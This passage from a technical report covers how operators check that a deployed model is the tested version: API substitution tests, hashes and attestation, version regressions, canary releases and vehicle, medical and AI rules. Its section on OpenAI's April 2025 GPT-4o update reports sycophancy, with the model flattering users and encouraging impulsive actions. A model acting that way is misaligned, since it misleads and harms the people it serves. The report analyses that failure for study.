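These results come from their own test. They also tried two others, including the 2024 test, and neither reliably detected the eight-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Programming and mathematics prompts gave much the same result for these two models. The eight-bit versions may have behaved almost like the originals on these prompts, or the tests may have been too weak. Either way, passing such a test does not show that a model is unquantized.

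As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two types of graphics processor. Their test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and the 2024 test in 8% to 14%, both above the intended 5%. The 2024 test also raised an alarm in every trial of one Mistral service because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

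Honest services may also use a different temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), penalise repetition or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, sets its alarm threshold by testing the genuine model under 16 to 19 such configurations. When the two earlier tests also had to accept all of these configurations, they never detected a service that replaced 10% of 200 answers.

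API-TAIL calculates how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, compared with how unlikely that model's own answers typically are. It then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations less likely than expected. This helps distinguish an unusual temperature, which shifts all the answers together, from a substitute model, which produces a few odd ones. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 10% of 200 answers replaced, the test detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings, but in one setting it detected none, even with 400 answers.

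### One-word answers and tests for drift

Long answers take time and money, so recent tests use very short ones. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for things like a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a coin flip. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. For the typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time, and the most common answers differ between models.

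With all 40 combinations of ten questions and four languages, Bruckner could set a threshold at which the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of others. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6%. The genuine cases compared two halves of the answers from one model in one collection, which is easier than comparing a model on two different systems. When two providers offered the same model, their answers differed more than those of different models in 10 of 34 pairs, and Bruckner does not claim to know why.

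Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare models using five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests in total. For each question, they calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models are the same. They combine the five p-values in a way that lets one strong result make the combined value small. With equal weights, p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give a combined value of about 0.005, although four of the five questions gave little evidence of a difference.

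One study tested 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute and reported high detection rates at less than five cents per check. Changing the settings could also trigger an alarm when the model was the same, and how often this happened varied by model.

If there is no trusted copy, a tester can compare a service's current output with its earlier output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this with only the first token of each answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, using the probabilities that the services reported for a single token. With over half a million checks, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced more than 25,000 false alarms, so the study reported a change only if the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also large in absolute terms.

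A fleet that runs its behaviour test at every start has the same problem. If 1,000 drones each start 100 times a year, even one false alarm per 1,000 starts interrupts 100 flights a year.

### When the operator owns the platform

None of these studies tested a model on a vehicle, satellite or sensor. An operator who owns the platform and holds the weights has advantages a cloud customer lacks.

First, an operator can control the randomness by fixing the sampling seed, which is the starting value of the random-number generator, or by making the model always choose the most likely token. The operator can then compare the two models' text directly. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues instead compare distributions and do not rely on a shared seed. Direct comparison is fragile because a rounding difference can change one token when two are almost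 equally likely, and all the text after it may then differ.

A better test feeds the recorded answer into the installed model one token at a time and compares the probability it calculates for each token with the recorded value. The comparison involves no random choice, and one changed token cannot affect the rest. Like the known-answer test on the survey drone, it needs a tolerance, but it compares probabilities instead of the four scores. It should also detect an eight-bit version more reliably, since quantization changes the probabilities even when the text looks the same, but this would need testing on the actual platform.

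The operator also knows the correct settings, so the test doesn't have to allow for 16 or more possible configurations. The test should detect faults such as a wrong temperature or a missing instruction.

Computing power is scarcer on the platform. At five tokens per second, generating 100 answers of 30 tokens takes ten minutes. The 10,000 trusted answers that Zhu and colleagues' method needs are less of a problem, because the developer can generate them once per version on a server. If a drone's language model has to be tested statistically, the single-token methods are the most practical, since they need only a few hundred very short answers.

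### What a hash, a quote and a behaviour test each show

A matching hash, an attestation quote and a passed behaviour test are evidence about different things. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) separate the claim that a tested system had some property from the claim that the system now in use is the one that was tested. They studied the version field that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, using 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. They found that none of the names, including the dated ones, reliably referred to a single configuration.

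A drone's operator has a firmer reference, because the hash in the manifest refers to exactly one file. But the hash does not cover the runtime or the label list in memory, so it settles only part of the second claim. The table shows how the three kinds of evidence deal with faults on the drone, assuming that the hash covers the package in storage and that the drone measures the model when loading it.

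| Fault | Matching hash | Attestation quote | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in a stored eight-bit weight | Finds it | Finds it | Usually misses it |
| Version 7 still in memory | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the scores differ enough |
| Old label list still in memory | Misses it | Finds it only if the drone also measures the list | Finds it with a photo of each affected class |
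| Camera software swaps two colours | Misses it | Finds it only if the verifier checks that software | Misses it, because the test photos bypass the camera |
| Bit flips in memory after loading | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the change affects the test photos |
| Forged classifier program | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it if the program returns stored answers |
| Model already broken when signed | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only if the answers come from people or a working model |

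The colour fault needs a further test with live photos. Before take-off, the operator could point the drone at a board with known colours and a damaged insulator, and check the result.

Comparing version 8's answers with its own recorded answers can't reveal a model that was broken from the start, because the record contains the same mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires test photos labelled by people. The health check can use both the record and the labels. An answer that differs from the record points to a fault on the drone, while a wrong answer that matches the record points to a fault in version 8 itself.

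Ristea and Mavroudis regard attestation and behaviour tests as complementary, partly because they depend on different assumptions. Attestation needs a security chip and the cooperation of whoever runs the machine. Behaviour tests work from outside, but someone who knows the test inputs can tune a new model to give the old answers on them. Sending more queries doesn't reveal a change that never affects the inputs the tester uses.

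When the hash check and the behaviour test disagree, the result helps to locate the fault. If the hash matches but the behaviour test fails, the operator should check the preprocessing, the runtime or the memory, because reinstalling the model will probably not help. If the hash differs but the behaviour test passes, the damage may be harmless on the test photos, but its effect on other photos is unknown, so the drone should download the damaged chunk again before it flies.

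## New errors from an update that arrived intact

Version 8 can pass every check on the drone and still be worse than version 7 on some power lines. The developer may miss this, because the average test score doesn't show which photos each version gets wrong.

### Counting fixes and new errors

Suppose people have labelled 10,000 test photos, and the developer runs both versions on all of them. Version 7 gets 95% right and version 8 gets 96%. Comparing the answers photo by photo gives these counts:

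| | Version 8 right | Version 8 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Version 7 wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The 200 photos that version 7 got right and version 8 gets wrong are called negative flips. Version 8 makes 100 fewer errors than version 7, but half of its 400 errors are new.

To turn this count into a rate, *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides it by all the cases, which gives 2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 2.1%. The two rates differ much more when the old model is less accurate. If it is right only 40% of the time, the second rate is 2.5 times the first.

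McNemar's paired test shows whether chance could explain the improvement. It uses only the 500 photos that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these photos would be as likely to be a new error as a fix. The expected number of new errors would then be 250, with a standard deviation of √500/2, or about 11. The actual number, 200, is 4.5 standard deviations lower. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 tests.

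Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the net gain. If an update fixes a fraction p_F of n cases and breaks a fraction p_R, the variance of the net gain is

n[p_F + p_R − (p_F − p_R)²].

Here the variance is 10,000 × (0.03 + 0.02 − 0.0001) = 499, so the standard deviation is 22. The 95% interval for the net gain is 100 ± 44 photos, or 0.56 to 1.44 percentage points of accuracy. A test with only 1,000 photos would be much weaker, because with 30 fixes and 20 new errors, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one test in five.

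Version 8 is therefore better on average, on photos like those in the test. A breakdown by operating condition can look very different:

| Condition | Photos | Version 7 errors | Fixed | New errors | Version 8 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and dry | 7,000 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 160 |
| Frosted | 2,000 | 250 | 160 | 20 | 110 |
| Rusty | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 130 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 400 |

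On rusty insulators, accuracy falls from 96% to 87%. If the other two conditions stay in the same ratio to each other, version 8 is worse overall on any line where more than 19% of the photos show rusty insulators. On a coastal line where half the photos do, version 8 would make about 800 errors in 10,000 photos, compared with 456 for version 7.

The type of error matters too. If version 8 mostly corrects false alarms that version 7 raised on healthy insulators, and its new errors are mostly missed cracks, the operator saves some inspection trips but misses more cracks.

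A breakdown can also mislead. If the developer tests 20 conditions separately at the 5% level, about one will show a difference by chance even if the versions are equally good. Irankhah and Arif correct for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The 100 new errors and 10 fixes for rusty insulators would easily pass. Small groups can also hide errors. If the test set has only 20 photos of insulators with birds' nests and version 8 gets them all right, its error rate on such photos could still be as high as 14%.

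### Research on regressions between versions

People who work with a model learn where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she doesn't know she should now check those predictions.

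Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with paid online workers in a game. An assistant suggested whether an object was defective, and the worker could accept the suggestion or give up the reward to get a perfect answer. Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average, and workers could profit only by learning which objects it got wrong.

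Halfway through 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they earned less than with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the assistant. The drone's operator could have the same problem. If the people who review its photos have learned to double-check frosted insulators and skip rusty ones, they will check the wrong photos after the update.

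Flips also occur when the task hasn't changed. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these differences are new errors, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the images without raising overall accuracy. Yan and colleagues also trained two classifiers of plants and animals from the same general-purpose weights, and these still had 7.8% negative flips.

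More recent studies find large differences between tasks. Irankhah and Arif replaced a keyword search with three neural search models. A developer might make the same change to a document assistant like the one Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested on a Raspberry Pi. A search succeeded if a relevant passage was among the first ten results. On one set of general questions, one of the new models fixed 1,422 searches and broke 63 of the 1,600 that had worked, or 3.9%. On a set of financial questions, the same model broke 38 of the 306 that had worked, or 12.4%.

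The rate of new errors also depends on the definition of success. On questions that need several passages, the three models broke 1.9% to 2.4% of the successful searches when one relevant passage was enough, and 12.3% to 17.3% when Irankhah and Arif required all of them. A drone developer who counts any flag on a damaged insulator as correct would likewise miss an update that makes the model confuse "cracked" with "missing".

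### What fewer flips cost

Developers can train a model to make fewer new errors. Yan and colleagues penalise the new model during training for differences between its scores and the old model's. The penalty is six times as large on images that the old model got right, so training does less to make the new model copy the old one's mistakes.

They tested this on an update from a small classifier, ResNet-18, to a larger one, ResNet-50. Negative flips fell from 4.89% to 2.92% of the images, but the new model's error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.53%. Per 10,000 images, the method prevented 197 new errors and gave up 265 fixes, so the model made 68 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which photos people check. If they already review the kinds of photo the old model handled badly, they will catch the errors that the new model fails to fix. New errors appear in photos that the old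 model handled well, which they may never check.

Reducing flips can cause a much larger rise in the error rate. When Yan and colleagues changed both the model and its training data, one version of the method cut flips from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the error rate from 23.8% to 28.6%. For every 10,000 images, it prevented 122 flips but made about 475 more errors overall. Averaging the scores of 16 separately trained models reduced flips without raising the error rate, but the drone would have to store and run all 16.

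*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies updates that add new classes. Such updates tend to cause many flips because the new classes crowd the old ones, so a small change in the scores can change the answer. The method favours the new classes during training and removes this advantage afterwards, which forces the model to separate the old classes more clearly. It also trains the model to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one.

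On the image collection ImageNet, the method reduced flips from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost the same overall error rate (32.76%, compared with 32.88% without it). Errors on the old classes fell by 3.7 percentage points, so errors on the new classes must have risen. If the drone's developer added a class for a new type of insulator damage, this method could reduce errors on the four existing classes but increase them on the new one.

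Besides causing flips on ordinary images, an update can make a model easier to fool with manipulated inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes this problem and notes that the method of Yan and colleagues was not designed to prevent it.

Another option is to keep the old model and use it for cases the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that predicts these cases, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. They compared six pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and no signal worked best across all of them.

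They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe, by 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks. In the other two, the old model's own mistakes largely cancelled the benefit. The platform also needs room for both models, and some of the signals require running both on every request.

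### Running the new model silently beside the old one

A test set may not include the conditions on next week's flight. In shadow mode, the new model processes the same live input as the old one and records its answers, but only the old model's answers are used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after offline and simulator tests and before a limited release.

The drone can do this with its two slots. Version 7 labels the photos for the survey, and version 8 labels the same photos for a separate log. If the survey resembles the 10,000 test photos, the two versions will disagree on between 500 and 700 of them, depending on how often both are wrong in different ways. People then have to label only these photos, because photos that get the same label from both versions don't affect the difference in accuracy. That takes at most 35 minutes, compared with about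 eight hours for the whole survey. This comparison doesn't reveal the errors that both versions share.

Shadow mode needs extra computing time and memory. If the board can't run both models during the flight, the drone can run version 8 on the stored photos after landing.

A slow link limits what the operator can learn. Only three full photos fit into one radio contact, so a technician has to copy the others by cable. A satellite could send down the number of disagreements between the two model versions in a few bytes, but the operator couldn't tell from that number which version was right.

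Shadow mode is less informative for a model that steers. If version 8 would have turned left where version 7 turned right, the log records version 8's choice but not what would have followed from it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a design for updating robots' skills, therefore follows shadow mode with a controlled activation that depends on the setting. The same new version might run freely in simulation, run with restrictions on a real robot, and be barred from running near people.

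### Staged release and its statistics

In a staged release, the operator first updates a small part of the fleet, called the canary, and extends the update to more devices only if the results are good. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for robots and vehicles, monitors the canary for a fixed period and restores the old version if the new one fails. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), returning to the old version may also mean restoring the old data pipeline and feature definitions.

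A trial without failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. For failures at a constant average rate, the reasoning is the same as for the photos in the known-answer test. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per hour is

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 50 drones fly for 20 hours each without a failure, the trial covers 1,000 flight hours and rules out only failure rates above about 3 per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly 20 hours a week could therefore still have up to about 60 failures a week. If the true rate is 1 per 1,000 hours, the trial has a 37% chance of showing no failures.

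Each failure during the trial raises the bound:

| Failures in 1,000 hours | 95% upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |

To exclude failure rates above 1 per 10,000 hours, the operator needs 30,000 flight hours without a failure. Fifty drones, each flying 20 hours a week, would take 30 weeks to reach that total.

Like those of the known-answer test, the trial's results apply only to conditions like those it covered. The formula also works only if someone notices every failure. Crashes are easy to count, but an overlooked crack goes uncounted until someone inspects the insulator.

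Staged release also has a drawback, since most of the fleet keeps the old model during the trial. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on 13 streams of data that changed over time. Their system tests each retrained model in two canary stages and can return to the old one. They scored it by its number of correct predictions, minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than that for one wrong prediction, leaving out the canary stages improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

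That is evidence against long trials if retraining takes few resources and all errors are equally serious. It applies less to a drone or a car, because the score counted every error equally, and one crash can do far more harm than thousands of wrong labels.

Sadeghian and colleagues also distinguish measurements an operator can make immediately from those that have to wait for correct answers. If repair crews take six weeks to confirm the drone's findings, the operator can compare the two versions' accuracy only on photos at least six weeks old. Checks on the input, such as the photos' average brightness, don't need correct answers and can reveal a faulty camera the same day.

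### When reports are late or missing

Poor connections make staged releases harder. *Umbilical Choir* (2025), a system for staged releases to computers outside the data centre, cannot always push updates to them because some are behind firewalls or in private networks. Instead, each computer checks with its parent at intervals for updates. The drones also have to check for updates themselves, so the first to install version 8 will be those with the best coverage. If these fly mostly over lowland lines near towns, the trial will not include the frosted lines in the mountains. The operator should choose the trial group at random within each region before the release and wait for those drones to install the update.

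Missing reports can hide failures. Suppose one drone in ten doesn't report in an ordinary week because it is out of reach, so about five in a trial group of 50 will be silent. If version 8 also disables the radio on four drones, about nine will be silent, and every report that arrives will be good. Chance alone produces nine or more silent drones in about 6% of ordinary weeks, so the operator may not suspect anything. A second group of 50 that stays on version 7 in the same regions would help show how many silent drones are normal.

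The operator should also count only the hours that drones have reported. With 41 reports of 20 hours each, the upper bound is 3.7 failures per 1,000 hours instead of 3, and even this bound assumes that the drones that have not reported did as well as the others.

When fault reports arrive late, more drones install the faulty update. If 100 drones install it each day and a report takes a week to arrive, another 700 will have installed it before the operator learns of a fault that occurred on the first day. To keep that number below 50, the operator can let at most seven drones install the update each day.

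Withdrawing an update from the server stops new downloads but doesn't affect drones that already have it. A drone with version 8 in slot B may start it days after the operator has discovered a fault in it. To prevent this, the drone could require a fresh signed approval before starting a new version. A drone that is out of contact would then stay on version 7, which is safe if version 8 is faulty but harmful if version 8 fixes an urgent problem.

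### The Jeep 4xe update of October 2025

Jeep owners had this problem in October 2025, according to Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025). After an over-the-air update, some Wrangler 4xe hybrids lost power, showed warning lights and would not shift back into drive. One owner had installed the update in the morning and was driving at 70 miles per hour on an interstate when the engine shut off. Vehicles without the update seemed to work normally.

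A Jeep representative wrote on an owners' forum that the update was for the telematics module, which connects the vehicle to the mobile network, and that Jeep had cancelled it on the evening of 10 October. But Jeep could not cancel or remove the update on vehicles that had already downloaded it, even if the driver had not yet seen a message about it.

A post the next day announced a fix. To receive it, the vehicle had to be switched on for at least ten minutes in good cellular coverage, which a driver stranded on a remote road might not have. Some owners reported that the fix worked, but others still had problems. Jalopnik relied mainly on forum posts and had no reply from Stellantis, Jeep's parent company, by publication, so the number of affected vehicles and the exact fault remain unclear. The article doesn't mention a machine-learning model.

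The drone returns to the old version if the update isn't confirmed within three trial starts, but this might not catch a fault like this one. At least one vehicle drove for some time before it failed, so a health check that ran only at start-up could have confirmed the update before the fault appeared. A drone that confirms version 8 only after several complete flights would be more likely to catch such a fault.

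### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Even an operator who can reach every copy of a model at any time may release a bad update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update a few days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

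The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

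Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests and then gave the model to a small number of users, much like a canary group. The offline tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

The trial with users had a weakness that adding more users would not have fixed. It measured what users liked, partly through the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had used in training, and users may well like a model that flatters them. The drone's developer could make a similar mistake by training version 8 on labels that version 7 produced and then testing it on more labels from version 7. Any error that version 7 made regularly would then count as correct in both training and testing.

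OpenAI started the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

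OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the measured results look good. It also plans to add sycophancy tests and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers who give direct feedback.

On the drone, the equivalent of changing the system prompt is lowering the threshold. Once the operator knows that version 8 misses cracks in rusty insulators, they can send a new signed manifest with a lower threshold, which takes less than a second to download. The drone would then flag more healthy insulators but miss fewer cracks until it can return to version 7 or download a corrected model.

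## Rules and records that tie a deployed model to a tested version

Once the operator lowers the drone's threshold from 0.4 to 0.3, the drone no longer runs the version that the developer tested. The weights are the same, but version 8 now flags different photos, so the recorded test results no longer apply. Whether the operator may make this change alone depends on what the approval of version 8 covers.

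### What an approval covers

An approval applies to a named version under stated conditions. Suppose the power company that owns the lines has accepted version 8 after seeing its results on 10,000 test photos. The acceptance covers the package with a particular hash, used with a threshold of 0.4, one type of camera and one version of the runtime. It applies only to lines where at most 19% of the photos show rusty insulators, because above that share version 8 makes more errors than version 7.

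An update takes the drone outside this approval if it changes any of the four files, even just the label list. An operating-system update that replaces the runtime has the same effect, even if the model is unchanged. The drone also leaves the approved conditions if the operator sends it to a rusty coastal line, but every hash still matches, so the operator has to check flight plans as well as files.

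Traditionally, a vehicle authority tests an example of a new type and approves it before sale, and the manufacturer then builds cars that match it. This process doesn't fit cars whose software is updated over the air years later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, an action plan for a UN workshop in November 2025 proposed ways for manufacturers to show compliance at specific points in time, not only when a vehicle goes on sale.

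### Vehicles: UN Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156 sets the conditions for approving vehicles that can receive software updates. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). Under the definitions in Glama's copy of the English text, *UN Regulation No. 156*, software includes digital data as well as instructions, so a model's weights count as software. They also treat a change to configuration parameters as an update, so a new threshold counts as one.

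A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it prepares and delivers updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority also tests a vehicle to check that the manufacturer has put its documented measures into practice. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026 it has also applied to every new complete vehicle whose manufacturer updates approved characteristics after registration.

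The RX software identification number (RXSWIN) links a car to its approval, with X standing for the number of another UN regulation. In an example from the certification company UL Solutions, the number for steering software begins with RX79, after Regulation No. 79, and continues with the manufacturer's own identifier. For each number, the manufacturer keeps an auditable register of the software it covers, with versions and integrity data such as hashes, before and after every update. An inspector can read the number or the software versions through the car's diagnostic port.

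Two different models can share the same number, because the manufacturer has to change it only if an update leads to an extended or new type approval. This could happen if a carmaker retrains a lane-keeping model and concludes that the approval is unaffected. The hashes in the register would differ, but a technician who reads only the number could not tell the models apart. UL Solutions recommends a unique number for each software version, which would solve the problem but goes further than the regulation.

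Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must check that it is compatible with the last known configuration of the target vehicles. It must also assess whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". The manufacturer makes this judgement itself and must record it, along with confirmation that the update passed its tests. The regulation does not specify how well an updated model must perform.

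If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start installing only if it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, recover. The user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, but the specifications don't require the vehicle to report this to the manufacturer. An update probably doesn't count as failed if it installs correctly but the new model then overlooks pedestrians.

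ISO 24089, *Road vehicles – Software update engineering*, covers the same topics as the regulation in more detail, from the manufacturer's organization to the campaign that delivers an update to a fleet. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest applicable standard. A UN interpretation document refers to it as support, but manufacturers can show compliance without using either document. Like the regulation, the standard is mainly about process.

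In November 2025, the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations voted 42 to 0 to adopt a revision of the regulation, called the 01 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. Such changes take effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). An amendment to another regulation, adopted at the same session, took effect on 4 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the 01 series probably did at about the same time.

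Under one reading of the revision, given in a document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN for every system approval it assesses in the process, except for systems it does not plan to update. A further proposal would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering, and let a manufacturer apply for separate approvals for the software in registered and new vehicles. The UN working party discussed this proposal in September 2026 and asked for amendments to it to be on the agenda of its next session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*, 2026).

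### Medical devices: a plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get approval for certain future changes when it first applies to sell a device, by describing them in a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then update the device's AI software without a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

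StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a plan. For the drone's classifier, they could look like this:

1. The description of modifications allows retraining on new photos from the same camera, with the same network and the same four classes.
2. The modification protocol describes how the developer collects and labels photos, retrains the model, tests it and delivers it. It also sets the results that a new version must reach, such as 95% accuracy overall and, in each operating condition, a loss of no more than two percentage points against the approved version.
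3. The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of these changes and explains how the tests limit the risks.

Adding a fifth class for a new kind of damage would fall outside this plan and need a new approval.

The guidance is not binding, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The binding parts are the FDA-authorized plan and a 2022 law that lets manufacturers make changes that follow the plan without a new application. A plan requires the manufacturer to collect evidence of how each new version behaves before releasing it, but this evidence does not show which version each hospital has.

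### The European Union: substantial modification and security updates

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a provider has to assess a system again after a substantial modification. This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documentation do not count.

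This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself. The Act requires evidence of accuracy and robustness, a documented process and automatic logs. It doesn't require a provider to prove which version is running on each device.

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to systems classified through the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and a classifier that determines which insulators a crew repairs might count as such a component. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, so an update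 can bring an old system within the Act.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital parts but leaves out cars and medical devices that other EU laws regulate. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties start, manufacturers must distribute security updates securely and without delay, usually free of charge. Where applicable, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. The product must also protect its programs and data against unauthorized changes and report corruption. These protections give some evidence of what is installed, but evidence of how it behaves only where security is concerned. A model that overlooks rusty cracks has no security flaw, so this law would not require the developer to replace it.

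The two kinds of duty can conflict. Suppose the drone's runtime has a security flaw and the developer releases a fix. The Cyber Resilience Act favours installing the fix at once, but version 8 would then run on software that the developer hasn't tested it with. Under the act, a security update that leaves the intended purpose unchanged normally isn't a substantial modification, but the operator still doesn't know whether the classifier gives the same answers on the repaired runtime.

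### Weapons: testing after every change

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires new verification and testing after any change made to a system following its initial operational testing, to ensure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Where feasible, testers use automated regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version and look for new operating states, meaning situations in which the system behaves differently than before. Those states then need further tests. Retraining a model is a change, so it also triggers this requirement.

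The directive requires evidence of how a weapon behaves, but it is less specific about how a unit in the field proves that its weapon has the version that passed testing.

| Rule | Proof of what is installed | Proof of how it behaves | Documented process |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Partial: readable number or version in the car, hashes in a register | The manufacturer's confirmation that the update passed its tests | Yes, with audits |
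| ISO 24089 | Records of update campaigns | No required performance level | Yes |
| FDA change plan | Not its main subject | Yes, against criteria set in advance | Yes |
| AI Act | Versions in the documentation, not proof for each device | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Partial: protection against changes and reports of corruption | Security only | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not its main subject | Yes, after every change | Yes |

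An investigator usually has to establish which version a particular platform was running on a particular day. A manufacturer or operator can comply with any of these rules and still be unable to identify that version.

### The record for an investigator

Suppose an insulator breaks on 10 June and brings down a live line. Drone 17 had photographed the insulator two days earlier and flagged nothing. The drone works from a remote site, where a local crew copies its results by cable, and it has not connected to the operator's server since 1 June.

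The investigator needs one record for each released version and one for each drone. The developer can write the first when signing the package. For version 8, with invented hashes, it could look like this:

| Entry | Version 8 |
|---|---|
| Manifest | Sequence number 8, hash 7c1e…04b2, signed on 20 May |
| Files | Names and hashes of the model, preprocessing settings, label list and thresholds |
| Conversion steps | Hash of the trained weights, converter release and settings, compiler, type of processor; no quantization |
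| Tested with | Board revision, runtime, backend and camera |
| Test results | 9,600 of 10,000 photos right; 870 of 1,000 rusty ones right; 200 new errors compared with version 7 |
| Test photos | Hash of the collection, and the people who labelled it |
| Approved for | Lines where at most 19% of photos show rusty insulators |

Some of these entries are easy to forget, such as the rounding setting, without which Liu and Tsai could not rebuild a publisher's quantized files exactly. For an assistant's document collection, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend recording the examples that the publisher used to calibrate any score threshold. The drone's developer should likewise record the examples used to calibrate the threshold of 0.4.

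The second record changes with every contact. On 22 June, it could contain these entries for three drones:

| Entry | Drone 12 | Drone 17 | Drone 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version sent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
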